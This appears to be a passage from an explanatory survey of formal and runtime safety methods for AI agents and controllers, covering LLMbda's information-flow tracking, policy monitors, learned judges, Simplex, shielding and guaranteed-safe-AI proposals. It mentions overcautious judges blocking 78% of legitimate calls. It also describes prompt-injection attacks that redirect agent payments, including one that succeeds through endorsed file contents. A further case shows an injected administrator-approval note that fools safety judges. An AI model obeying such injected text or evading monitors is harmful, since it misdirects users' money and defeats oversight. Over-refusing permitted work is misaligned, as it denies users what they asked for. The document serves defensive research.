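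Data can also affect a result without the program copying it, for example by determining which instructions run. Garby, Gordon and Sands report in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (2026) that earlier trackers missed some of these indirect flows. They built a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved that its tracking has no such gaps.

### How LLMbda runs an agent

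LLMbda is a lambda calculus (a minimal language in which programs consist of functions) with added operations for talking to a model. A program can send a prompt and receive a reply, fork the conversation to create a temporary copy, or clear the conversation. Every value has a label, and the conversation's label combines the labels of everything sent so far. The interpreter also keeps a control label, written *pc*, for the data that determined which instructions are now running. If an untrusted value determines which branch of a program runs, everything that branch computes gets the label U.

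Take the bill in the untrusted file again:

1. The agent's program reads the file, and the file tool labels the text U.
2. The program forks the conversation, clears the copy, and uses it to ask the model for the account number. The copy now has the label U, and so does the reply.
3. The program discards the copy, so the main conversation is still trusted.
4. The program passes the account number to the payment function, which requires a trusted recipient. The number has the label U, so the run stops.

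The model's reply can be code that the interpreter runs. That code initially carries the label of the conversation that produced it, so an attacker who controls the reply still cannot produce a trusted account number.

### The noninterference theorem

Noninterference means that data an observer cannot see has no effect on what the observer can see. In LLMbda, an observer at level *m* sees only values whose labels are all in *m*. The observer for studying attacks through untrusted data sees everything except untrusted values, so *m* = {S}.

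Let *C* be a conversation and *e* a program. Two conversations or programs are related by ~ₘ if they look the same to the observer. The model's replies are random, so a program has several possible results. ⟦pc ⊢ C, e⟧ₘ gives the probability of each result, as the observer sees it. Garby and colleagues proved that for every *m*:

```
if    C₀ ~ₘ C₁  and  e₀ ~ₘ e₁
then  ⟦pc ⊢ C₀, e₀⟧ₘ  ⌣  ⟦pc ⊢ C₁, e₁⟧ₘ
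```

In words, if two starting points differ only in data the observer can't see, the probabilities of the results the observer can see are compatible. The symbol ⌣ means compatible, and its definition is:

```
μ ⌣ ν   if there is an ω such that
        μ ≤ ω and ν ≤ ω for every result,
        and the probabilities in ω add up to at most 1
```

Suppose an agent that pays either Alice or Bob runs twice, and the only difference between the runs is the text of an untrusted file. A run that stops at a failed check counts as unfinished.

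| Results with the first file | Results with the second file | Smallest total for ω | Does the theorem permit this? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice 100% | Bob 100% | 200% | No |
| Alice 80%, Bob 20% | Alice 80%, Bob 20% | 100% | Yes |
| Alice 80%, unfinished 20% | Alice 50%, unfinished 50% | 80% | Yes |
| Alice 50%, unfinished 50% | Bob 50%, unfinished 50% | 100% | Yes |

If a program always finishes, the probabilities of its outcomes add up to 100%, and two such sets of probabilities are compatible only if they are identical. The last two rows are possible because the theorem is termination-insensitive, meaning it lets hidden data affect whether a run finishes. In the last row, the model might choose between Alice and Bob at random, and the file might then stop every run that chose one of them. An attacker who can stop runs this way has some influence over who gets paid.

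Garby and colleagues also proved a limit on this influence. The statistical distance between the two sets of probabilities is at most the average of their chances of not finishing. If an agent finishes 99% of the time with either file, the file can shift the probability of any visible result by at most one percentage point. The guarantee is much weaker for an agent that often fails to finish, and repeated runs give an attacker more chances.

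The proof uses a second version of the language that skips any computation that gets a label the observer cannot see, and returns an empty value instead. Hidden data therefore can't affect its results, and it produces each visible result at least as often as the real version does. Its probabilities serve as ω for both runs.

The theorem covers every LLMbda program, including code the model writes during a run, and doesn't assume the model behaves well. But it depends on correct labels. If a developer forgets to label a file as untrusted, the account number in it counts as trusted.

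Unlike Cedar's developers, Garby and colleagues run the program that their proofs are about. Their interpreter is a Lean function that also serves as the agent's harness. They proved that its results have the probabilities the theorem describes, provided that the model's replies follow a fixed probability distribution for each conversation. They believe it is the first agent harness whose running code has machine-checked security proofs. The proofs don't cover the code that contacts the model over the network, or Lean's compiler and runtime, which the harness depends on. Claude found a memory bug in that runtime in 2026.

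### The endorsement step

An agent that can never act on untrusted data is not much use, because a user may want it to pay a bill in an untrusted file. LLMbda has an explicit operation for this, `endorse`, which relabels an untrusted value as trusted.

One example in the paper is an agent that sorts incoming email into a few categories and puts the category in the subject of its reply. The send function would reject the category because it depends on an untrusted email, so the program first checks that it is one of the permitted categories and then endorses it, which marks it as trusted. An attacker can influence which category the agent chooses but cannot put arbitrary text in the subject line. If there are four categories, the attacker controls at most two bits of information in the subject.

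Endorsing an account number is riskier, because the attacker can then choose any account. A second theorem limits the damage to one kind of label. It splits each label into a part for trust and a part for secrecy, and shows that noninterference still holds for every observer who can already see all untrusted values:

```
if m includes every trust label, then noninterference holds at m,
even for programs that use endorse
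```

Endorsing an untrusted value can't release a secret, but it removes the guarantee that untrusted data has no effect on trusted results. An auditor can find every endorsement by searching the code for `endorse`.

### The banking test

Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in LLMbda and tested it on AgentDojo's banking tasks. The model first writes a plan as code and tries it on a made-up bank, where it can safely fix errors. The agent then runs the finished plan on AgentDojo's simulated bank. The model writes any endorsements into the plan before the agent reads untrusted data.

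They ran each of the 16 user tasks and each of the 144 pairs of a task and an attack three times with each model. They also reran CaMeL with its rule checks on and off, but some of CaMeL's runs under attack did not finish.

| System | Model | Tasks done without an attack | Tasks done under attack | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMbda agent | GPT-5.2 | 36 of 48 | 65% | 2 of 432 |
| LLMbda agent | Qwen3.7-plus | 36 of 48 | 63% | 0 of 432 |
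| LLMbda agent | MiMo-v2.5 | 31 of 48 | 59% | 0 of 432 |
| CaMeL, checks off | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 71% | 1 of 240 |
| CaMeL, checks off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 72% | 4 of 382 |
| CaMeL, checks on | GPT-5.2 | 18 of 48 | 30% | 0 of 231 |
| CaMeL, checks on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18 of 48 | 41% | 0 of 357 |

In total, attacks on the LLMbda agent succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs. The agent completed about as many tasks as CaMeL without its checks, and far more than CaMeL with them. The first comparison is imprecise because there were only 16 different tasks, so the margins of error are around 20 percentage points.

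The security figures show little about how well the labels and rules work, because nearly every attack in the benchmark fails without the rules. In 97 of the 144 pairs, the attack needs a tool or a file that the plan for the user's task would never include, so writing the plan before reading untrusted data is normally enough to stop it. With its checks off, CaMeL let through only 5 of 622 attacks.

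Both successful attacks on the LLMbda agent involved the same pair of user task and attack. The user asks the agent to read a file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file with a different payment request. The plan endorses the file's contents, so the money goes to the attacker. Without endorsement, the agent blocks this attack but can't do the genuine task either. Garby and colleagues note a similar failure in CaMeL's original evaluation and regard such cases as a limit of information-flow tracking in general. The firm's approved list would stop this theft because the attacker's account is not on it, so it makes sense to use both methods.

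The bank's tools in this test are functions written in LLMbda. Garby and colleagues list the handling of real outside tools and data sources as a limitation.

### What a monitor can enforce

Some policies are beyond any checker that only watches actions as they happen. In 2000, Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies*, identified the class of policies that such a monitor can enforce. As Basin et al. (2012) summarise the result, they have to be safety properties, which means that a monitor can judge compliance from the sequence of actions, and every violation happens at a definite point in that sequence. In symbols, a policy *P* (a set of permitted sequences) is a safety property if:

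```
for every sequence x that is not in P,
there is an n such that no continuation of
the first n actions of x is in P
```

*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) applies this idea to agents that use tools. A daily limit on payments to each recipient is a safety property, because once a payment exceeds the limit, nothing the agent does later can undo the violation. The monitor keeps a running total for each recipient and refuses any payment that would exceed the limit.

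The policy that every payment must eventually have a confirmation is outside the class. An agent that hasn't confirmed a payment might still do so tomorrow, so the monitor can never detect a definite violation. It can't block the payment in advance, because that would also block agents that were going to confirm. A monitor could enforce the policy if it could hold the payment until the confirmation arrived, but a checker that must allow or refuse each call at once cannot. In practice, the firm can use a stricter policy that is a safety property, such as allowing no new payment until the agent has confirmed the last one.

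Noninterference is also outside the class, because it compares two possible runs and a monitor observes only one. LLMbda therefore enforces a stricter condition that it can check in one run, by stopping the program when a value with the wrong label reaches a tool. This also stops some harmless runs, such as one in which the untrusted file contains the genuine bill.

### When a rule needs a judgement

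Both kinds of check need conditions that ordinary code can evaluate. Code can compare an account number with a list, but it cannot tell whether an email to a supplier is deceptive. The phishing message that passed Ali and colleagues' rules used a permitted sender, recipient and tool, and only its content was harmful.

Some of this can be turned back into facts that code can check. *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) requires the agent to state what each call will do in fixed fields, such as the destination and the maximum amount. A server treats these statements as unproved claims and checks that the actual amount is no higher than the claimed one, and that the claimed amount is no higher than the user authorised. Claims can make a decision stricter but never more lenient. These checks catch a false description of a payment, but the server does not check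 free text, where most deception would occur.

The alternative is a learned judge, a model that reads the proposed action and estimates whether it breaks a rule. A judge can cover harms that nobody can define in code. Ray used a judge with 3 billion parameters to check an agent's calls on AgentDojo, and successful attacks fell from 45 to 4 in 949 runs. But the judge blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and the share of tasks completed fell from 25% to 18%. A second judge with 7 billion parameters blocked only 12% of calls and hardly affected task completion, but 30 attacks succeeded.

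Some trade-off between missed attacks and false alarms is unavoidable. Ray shows that, for a given amount of information about a call, each rate of missed attacks has a minimum rate of false alarms that no combination of judges can improve on. More information can help, though. When Ray gave the judges pairs of calls that differed only in whether the instruction came from the user or from a tool's output, the 7-billion-parameter model rated the unauthorised call as riskier in 97% of pairs. The 3-billion-parameter model did so in 56%, barely better than chance.

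An attacker can also target the judge. When Ray added a short note about an administrator's approval to the text the judges saw, the share of violations missed rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of the 11 judges. Stronger models may improve all of these results, but a fixed rule about account numbers does not have this weakness.

Rules can also use a judge's estimates without turning each one into a yes or no. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a detector estimates that two messages have a 45% and a 25% chance of containing confidential information. With a threshold of 50%, a checker that looks at each message separately would let the agent send both. The chance that at least one is confidential is 59% if the two are independent, and could be as high as 70% if they are not. The paper's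 method calculates an upper limit for this combined risk and compares it with the threshold. It assumes that attackers cannot influence the detector's errors, and Ray's experiment makes that assumption hard to rely on.

A judge is safest behind the fixed rules, where it can refuse a call or send it to a person but can't approve one the rules forbid. The judge then stays out of the trusted base for the approved-list rule, because an attacker who controlled it still couldn't pay an unapproved account. It is still in the trusted base for any rule about deception. A poor judge can also do harm by refusing legitimate work until users switch it off.

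### Checking the rules

A firm that starts with two rules may have hundreds a few years later. Computers can check them quickly. In Ali and colleagues' timing test, checking 160 conditions took less than a hundredth of a millisecond. But as the rules multiply, it becomes hard for people to know what they allow together.

Cedar helps with this because a matching forbid rule always overrides any permit rule. The one forbid rule in the earlier example therefore bans payments to unapproved accounts, however many permit rules other people add. To confirm the ban, someone only needs to read that rule and check that it passed the validator. Similarly, in Progent, an organisation's general rules override the rules a model writes for each task.

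A program can also check changes to the rules. *Cedar* (2024) describes how to translate rules into logic so a solver can confirm that a rewritten set grants the same permissions as the old one. If the permissions differ, the solver can look for a request that one set allows and the other refuses. A person can understand such a request more easily than a long list of rules.

This works only if the rule language is limited. Ray proved that if rules can raise and lower two counters and test them for zero, no program can always tell whether a set of rules will ever block anything. Counters that only go up, with separate totals for each recipient, avoid this problem and are enough for spending limits and quotas. A firm that wants to check its rules should therefore be wary of a policy language as powerful as a general programming language.

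No solver can determine whether the firm has banned the right things, so people still have to read the important rules. They also have to control the data the rules refer to, such as the list of approved accounts, which Alhindi's coordinator agent could edit.

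## Overriding a learned controller when its command is unsafe

When a policy engine refuses a payment, the money stays where it is. Refusing a command isn't enough in a moving car, because something still has to brake. Engineers who build aircraft and other physical systems have therefore long paired a complex controller, which they can't fully check, with a simple one that they can. The simple controller takes over when the complex one's command would be unsafe.

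### The Simplex architecture

Sha's *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* explains the idea with sorting. Suppose engineers can prove a slow sorting program correct, but not a faster, more complicated one. They can still use the fast program safely. They give it a time limit and let it rearrange the items in a list, but not change, add or delete any. A short verified program then checks that the result is in order. If the fast program is late or wrong, the slow one sorts the list instead. For 1,000 items, the check takes 999 comparisons, while Bubble Sort, Sha's slow program, can take 499,500. The final list is always correct, even if the fast program fails.

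A controller's command is harder to check than a sorted list, because there may be no way to tell whether it is the right command. The Simplex architecture, which Sha set out in a 2001 paper, instead checks where the command would lead. If the command might make the system unstable, a switch rejects it. Otherwise the switch accepts it without confirming that it is right. Crenshaw (2008) describes the design as combining two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

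At each check, the system does the following:

1. It reads its current state from the sensors.
2. It gets a command from the complex controller, which may be a neural network.
3. It works out every state it could reach before the next check if it carried out that command.
4. If the backup controller could still keep the system safe from all of those states, it carries out the command.
5. Otherwise, it carries out the backup's command.

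Step 4 depends on the recoverable set, which is the set of states from which the backup can keep the system safe from then on. If *x* is the current state, *u* the command and *T* the longest time between checks, the rule is:

```
R = { x : if the backup takes over at x, the system stays safe }

allow u at x   when   every state reachable from x
                      under u within time T is in R
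```

The proof that this works is by induction, like the proof for a loop in SPARK. The system starts in R, and both the allowed commands and the backup keep it there, so it is always safe. The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller. An attacker who replaced that controller could make the ride unpleasant but not unsafe, so the controller is outside the trusted base. The trusted base includes the sensors, the test, the switch and the backup. If a neural network estimates the distance to an obstacle from camera images, that network is in the trusted base too.

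According to Sha, engineers have to verify that faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one or the switch, that the simple component runs on time, and that it works correctly despite any fault the design allows for. seL4 provides the kind of isolation needed for the first requirement.

The Boeing 777 uses a version of this design. Its normal flight controller, written for the 777, gives optimised control over a wide range of conditions. Its secondary controller uses control laws from the Boeing 747, which by Sha's account had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions in which the secondary controller can keep it stable. The evidence for the secondary controller is its service record, not a machine-checked proof. A service record is weaker evidence in principle because it covers only the conditions that aircraft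 have met, but few controllers with such a proof have flown nearly as much.

The 777 also has what Sha calls triple-triple redundancy in its hardware, which protects against failed parts. Software can be made redundant in a similar way by writing several different versions. According to Foo's slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Sha's 2001 paper found that splitting the development effort this way can raise or lower a system's reliability, depending on its architecture, and that having one simple and reliable core was what mattered.

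### A braking example

*How to Model and Prove Hybrid Systems with KeYmaera* (Quesel, Mitsch and colleagues, 2015) models a car whose controller can choose to accelerate or brake, and runs again within a fixed time. The same elements give a rule for a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed *v*, accelerates at *a*, brakes at *b*, and checks its distance from the obstacle at least every *T* seconds. The backup controller brakes until the car stops.

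A car that brakes at once needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*), so the recoverable set contains every state with at least that much road ahead. Before allowing the car to accelerate, the switch has to assume that it will do so for the whole interval:

```
distance covered while accelerating:   vT + aT²/2
speed at the next check:               v + aT
distance then needed to stop:          (v + aT)² / (2b)
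```

The switch allows acceleration only if the distance ahead is at least the sum of the first and last lines. Expanding the square gives:

```
v²/(2b) + vaT/b + a²T²/(2b) + vT + aT²/2

  =  v²/(2b) + (a/b + 1)(aT²/2 + vT)
```

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with braking of 5 m/s², acceleration of 2 m/s² and a check every 0.1 seconds, accelerating until the next check and then braking to a stop takes 40 + 1.4 × 2.01, or about 42.8 metres. Holding the speed steady until the next check and then braking takes 42.0 metres.

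| Distance ahead at 20 m/s | Accelerate | Hold speed | Brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42.8 m or more | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| 42.0 to 42.8 m | Refused | Allowed | Allowed |
| 40.0 to 42.0 m | Refused | Refused | Allowed |
| Under 40.0 m | Refused | Refused | Too late to stop in time |

The switch needs a margin above 40 metres because it must act before the car leaves the recoverable set. If it tested only whether the car could stop from its current position, it would let the car accelerate at 40.1 metres. A tenth of a second later, the car would be 38.1 metres from the obstacle, moving at 20.2 m/s and needing 40.8 metres to stop. Less frequent checks require a larger margin. With one check a second, the car would have to be 69.4 metres away before the switch could let it accelerate.

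Suppose rain limits the car's braking to 3 m/s². The car is 42.8 metres from the obstacle, so the switch allows it to accelerate, and the backup takes over at the next check. The car then has 40.8 metres left but needs 68 to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 12.8 m/s (46 km/h). The algebra is still correct and the switch worked as designed, but the proof assumed the braking available on a dry road.

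An engineer can put the wet-road figure into the formula, which raises the required distance to 70 metres. The car is then safe on both surfaces, though it keeps more distance than it needs on the dry one. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) takes a similar approach, with a proof that lets the braking power vary as long as it never falls below a stated minimum. Somebody still has to choose that minimum. If it were set for ice that allowed only 1 m/s², the car would always have to stay 206 metres back, and few people would buy such a car.

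### Monitors derived from proofs

Engineers can prove a rule like this and then make a mistake when they program the test. *ModelPlex* (Mitsch and Platzer, 2016) describes a method of the same name that avoids this by deriving the test from the proved model. The method runs in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that mix software with physical motion.

Prebet and colleagues illustrate it with a deliberately unrealistic car. The car is at position *p* on a line, the controller sets its velocity *v* directly at least every *T* seconds, and *p* must stay positive. KeYmaera X can prove this formula, given here in simplified notation:

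```
T > 0 and p > 0  →
   [ ( choose any v with p + T·v > 0 ;
       drive at v for at most T seconds )* ]  p > 0
```

The star means that the two steps repeat any number of times, and the square brackets mean that *p* > 0 holds after every possible run. The proof therefore covers trips of any length, and any controller that obeys the condition on *v*. ModelPlex turns the model into a test on the values just before and just after the controller runs, where a plus sign marks the values after:

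```
p⁺ = p   and   p + T·v⁺ > 0   and   t⁺ = 0
```

To pass the test, the controller must leave the position unchanged, choose a safe velocity and reset the clock *t*. If the car is at 10 metres and the test runs every half second, a velocity of −15 m/s passes and −25 m/s fails. The test doesn't depend on how the controller works, so it applies to a neural network as easily as to ordinary code.

Prebet and colleagues describe three ways to use such a test. The simplest, used in Simplex, is to have a fallback replace any command that fails. Neural networks often give a probability for each possible action, so the system can instead pick the most probable action that passes. Third, engineers can try to prove in advance that the network's output passes the test in every state the model allows and, if they succeed, run the network without a monitor. This takes a lot of computing but is useful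 where there is no obvious fallback.

Prebet and colleagues applied the method to a standard highway-driving problem with one lane and another car ahead or behind. They proved that a controller that obeys their conditions never collides, and then analysed two neural networks trained in the simulator supplied with the problem. A network can learn only the physics of its simulator, and this simulator did not match the written specification, although people had written both for the same exercise. After trying to fix the mismatches, they still found numerous cases in which the networks chose unsafe actions.

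ModelPlex can also check whether the real system behaves as the model predicts. If the car slows less than the model's equations allow, the system starts its fallback. In the rain example this comes too late, because the weak brakes can be detected only once the car is braking, and by then it has 40.8 metres left. Mitsch and Platzer state that they can guarantee safety only if the real system's deviation from the model has a known bound, so that engineers can leave enough room for it. Without a known bound, an early warning still gives the fallback its best chance of working but can't guarantee safety.

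The prover, KeYmaera X, also has a small trusted base. It has a lot of code that searches for proofs, but only a small core that applies the rules of the logic has to be correct, as with Rocq's proof checker. ModelPlex once relied on unverified outside tools to simplify its tests, so each simplified test needed a new proof. Mitsch and Platzer removed that step by moving the whole derivation into KeYmaera X.

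In *VeriPhy*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2018) also checked KeYmaera X itself in another prover, Isabelle/HOL. Their method extends the proof to the program that runs on the machine, including its arithmetic, because the original proof uses real numbers, which a computer can only approximate. They tested the resulting controllers and monitors on ordinary robots. The proof still assumes that the physical world fits the model, and the monitors check this assumption while the robot runs.

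### Shields for systems that are still learning

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and receiving rewards, so testing its actions for safety is especially valuable during training, when it has learned least. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield, computed in advance, that blocks unsafe actions during and after training.

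Shielding models safety as a game between the system and its environment. At each turn the environment does something the model allows, and then the system picks an action. The system loses if it ever reaches an unsafe state. A computer works out the winning region, which contains every state from which the system can stay safe no matter what the environment does. The shield allows an action only if it is certain to keep the system in this region. Simplex's recoverable set is similar but depends on one particular backup controller, so it can be smaller.

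Their example is a 100-litre water tank. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres a second when the valve is open and flows out at 0 to 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to reduce wear. The game has 602 states, few enough for a computer to solve completely. The solution gives a shield with two limits that nobody wrote into the rules. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds at full flow could add 6 litres. When the tank is nearly empty, the shield keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because a closed valve must stay closed for three seconds, during which up to 3 litres may flow out.

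Engineers can put the shield before the learner, where it supplies a list of safe actions, or after it, where it replaces unsafe choices. A shield placed after the learner also works with a finished controller that nobody can retrain. But the learner may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always corrects them. The shield then has to stay for as long as the controller runs, though the program that computes the shield can exit, like coreboot's early stages.

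*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) automates the whole process for small simulated worlds. In one, the agent must cross slippery ground to reach a goal without sliding into lava, and in another it must avoid an adversary. Its tool generates the model from the simulated world with a single call, so the user doesn't have to write or look at the model. The tool then computes the shield once, before training.

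This is convenient, and safe in a simulation because the simulation is the agent's whole world. For a real water tank, somebody has to write a model that includes everything the tank might do. In Alshiekh and colleagues' game, the shield wins if the environment does something the model rules out, because the shield has to work only in worlds that fit the model. If a pipe bursts and lets in 5 litres a second, an inflow the model rules out, the shield meets its specification even though the tank overflows.

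### The proposal for guaranteed safe AI

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) want to extend proof to all powerful AI. Hardware would run only programs that come with a proof that they meet its safety rules. Drones and DNA synthesisers would likewise act only after checking such a proof. AI could write the programs and the proofs, but not the proof checker, which can be very small. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that most of the programs would not be neural networks, whose workings they consider too messy to verify. AI would instead extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code.

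They argue that nothing weaker than proof is enough. A computer has a finite number of states, so if no proof of a safety property exists, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently capable AI may find it. This reasoning is sound for a completely described computer, but it doesn't limit how long the proof can be. A true property can have a proof too long for anyone to find or store, and an existing flaw can be just as hard to find.

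*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) describes a broader family of methods with the same aim. Each needs a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect the world, a safety specification, and a verifier that shows the AI meets the specification in that model. In the braking example, these are the equations of motion, the rule that the car must not reach the obstacle, and the algebra. The verifier may give an upper limit on the probability of harm instead of a proof that harm is impossible.

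Part of their argument is that testing is weak. They write that OpenAI had ChatGPT evaluated for months, but users got around its precautions within a day of its release. They also write that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% a decade.

Dalrymple and colleagues would also monitor the AI while it runs and disable it if the world model seems wrong. Since switching off a self-driving car's controller in traffic is dangerous, they ask for a trustworthy backup that can bring the system to a safe state. This design is close to Simplex with ModelPlex's check on the model. They add that an AI could be allowed to run only for a limited time before it is verified again, which makes the proof easier, just as a short check interval makes braking easier.

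In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro conceded that AI could not yet verify software well enough for their plan. AI has since become much better at this, as Claude's proofs for the OSS-Fuzz libraries show. The dispute is now mainly about the world model and the specification.

### The objections and the replies

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, says that a world model only moves the problem, because someone who doubted that the AI was safe now has to be convinced that the model matches reality. In the main example, the DNA synthesiser, proving that a new sequence is harmless to people would require a model that predicts its effects on the human body, and biologists don't know what much of human DNA does. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time listing specific threats and asking whether each one is a real problem,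 but still recommends formal verification as one method among several.

Dalrymple and colleagues anticipate this objection and give three replies. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If the model has at most a probability *ε* of being wrong at each step, a plan proved safe for *n* steps is safe with probability at least:

```
(1 − ε)ⁿ
```

A car that checks every 0.1 seconds takes 36,000 steps an hour. With a one-in-a-million chance of error per step, the formula gives about 96.5%, so even with a very good model, there is up to a 3.5% chance each hour that the proof doesn't apply. Someone also has to estimate *ε*, and for situations that nobody has met before, that estimate is close to a guess.

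They also argue that if an AI could reliably carry out complicated, dangerous plans, that would show accurate models are possible. This argument is probably weaker than it looks, because an attacker only needs a model good enough for one plan that works, while a verifier needs one that covers every plan an attacker might try.

Their last reply is that every approach to safety relies on beliefs about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This is right, and it is useful. In the braking example, anyone can see the figure of 5 m/s² and ask whether it holds in rain. But this is a reason to write models, and it doesn't show that the result should be called "guaranteed".

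Omohundro defended the plan in an online discussion, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. Omohundro argued that engineers can design systems to be verifiable, so they don't need a method that can verify every program. This was an answer to critics who cite the halting problem, which implies that no such method exists. Omohundro also argued that physicists already have a complete theory of everything in ordinary human experience, and that engineers have formal models based on it. Another participant replied that the links between the theory and the engineering models are patchy. For example, someone who knew only quantum field theory and had never seen water freeze could not work out how it freezes under pressure. In practice, engineers take measurements and then build in large margins for what their models leave out.

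A participant raised an even harder question about the specification. They accepted that a program can carry a proof that it never runs two motors in opposite directions, or that attackers cannot break it. But suppose the program must also never harm anything else, such as an old database server on the internet with an undiscovered flaw that a series of normal requests would trigger. The proof would have to cover every such flaw in every system the program might contact, and nobody knows what those flaws are. This problem applies directly to AI agents, which work largely by sending normal requests to other people's systems.

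Dalrymple and colleagues agree that a concept like harm is vague and that a simpler substitute can fail once an AI optimises for it. They suggest specifying the whole system instead of each part. For example, it is possible to formally define a collision, but not what it means to recognise a pedestrian correctly.

In the same discussion, Omohundro described a narrower aim: protecting infrastructure against attacks by AI, with software that has no security holes, hardware that doesn't leak keys, and controls on the computing power AIs can use. The participant who had asked whether anyone could prove the safety of a brain-like system agreed that this would be a useful supplement to other safety work, but pointed out that a hostile AI could act outside the protected infrastructure.

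The DNA synthesiser appears in both the narrow and the broad version of the plan. Dalrymple and colleagues consider it within easy reach to build a machine that provably cannot make certain pathogens. If those pathogens are on a list, the machine has to compare each order with the list, much as the payment checker compares account numbers. They also give the example of an AI that verifies that any given sequence, including a new one, carries a risk of harm below a set limit. Engineers could start on the synthesiser now, but the AI needs a model of human biology that doesn't exist.
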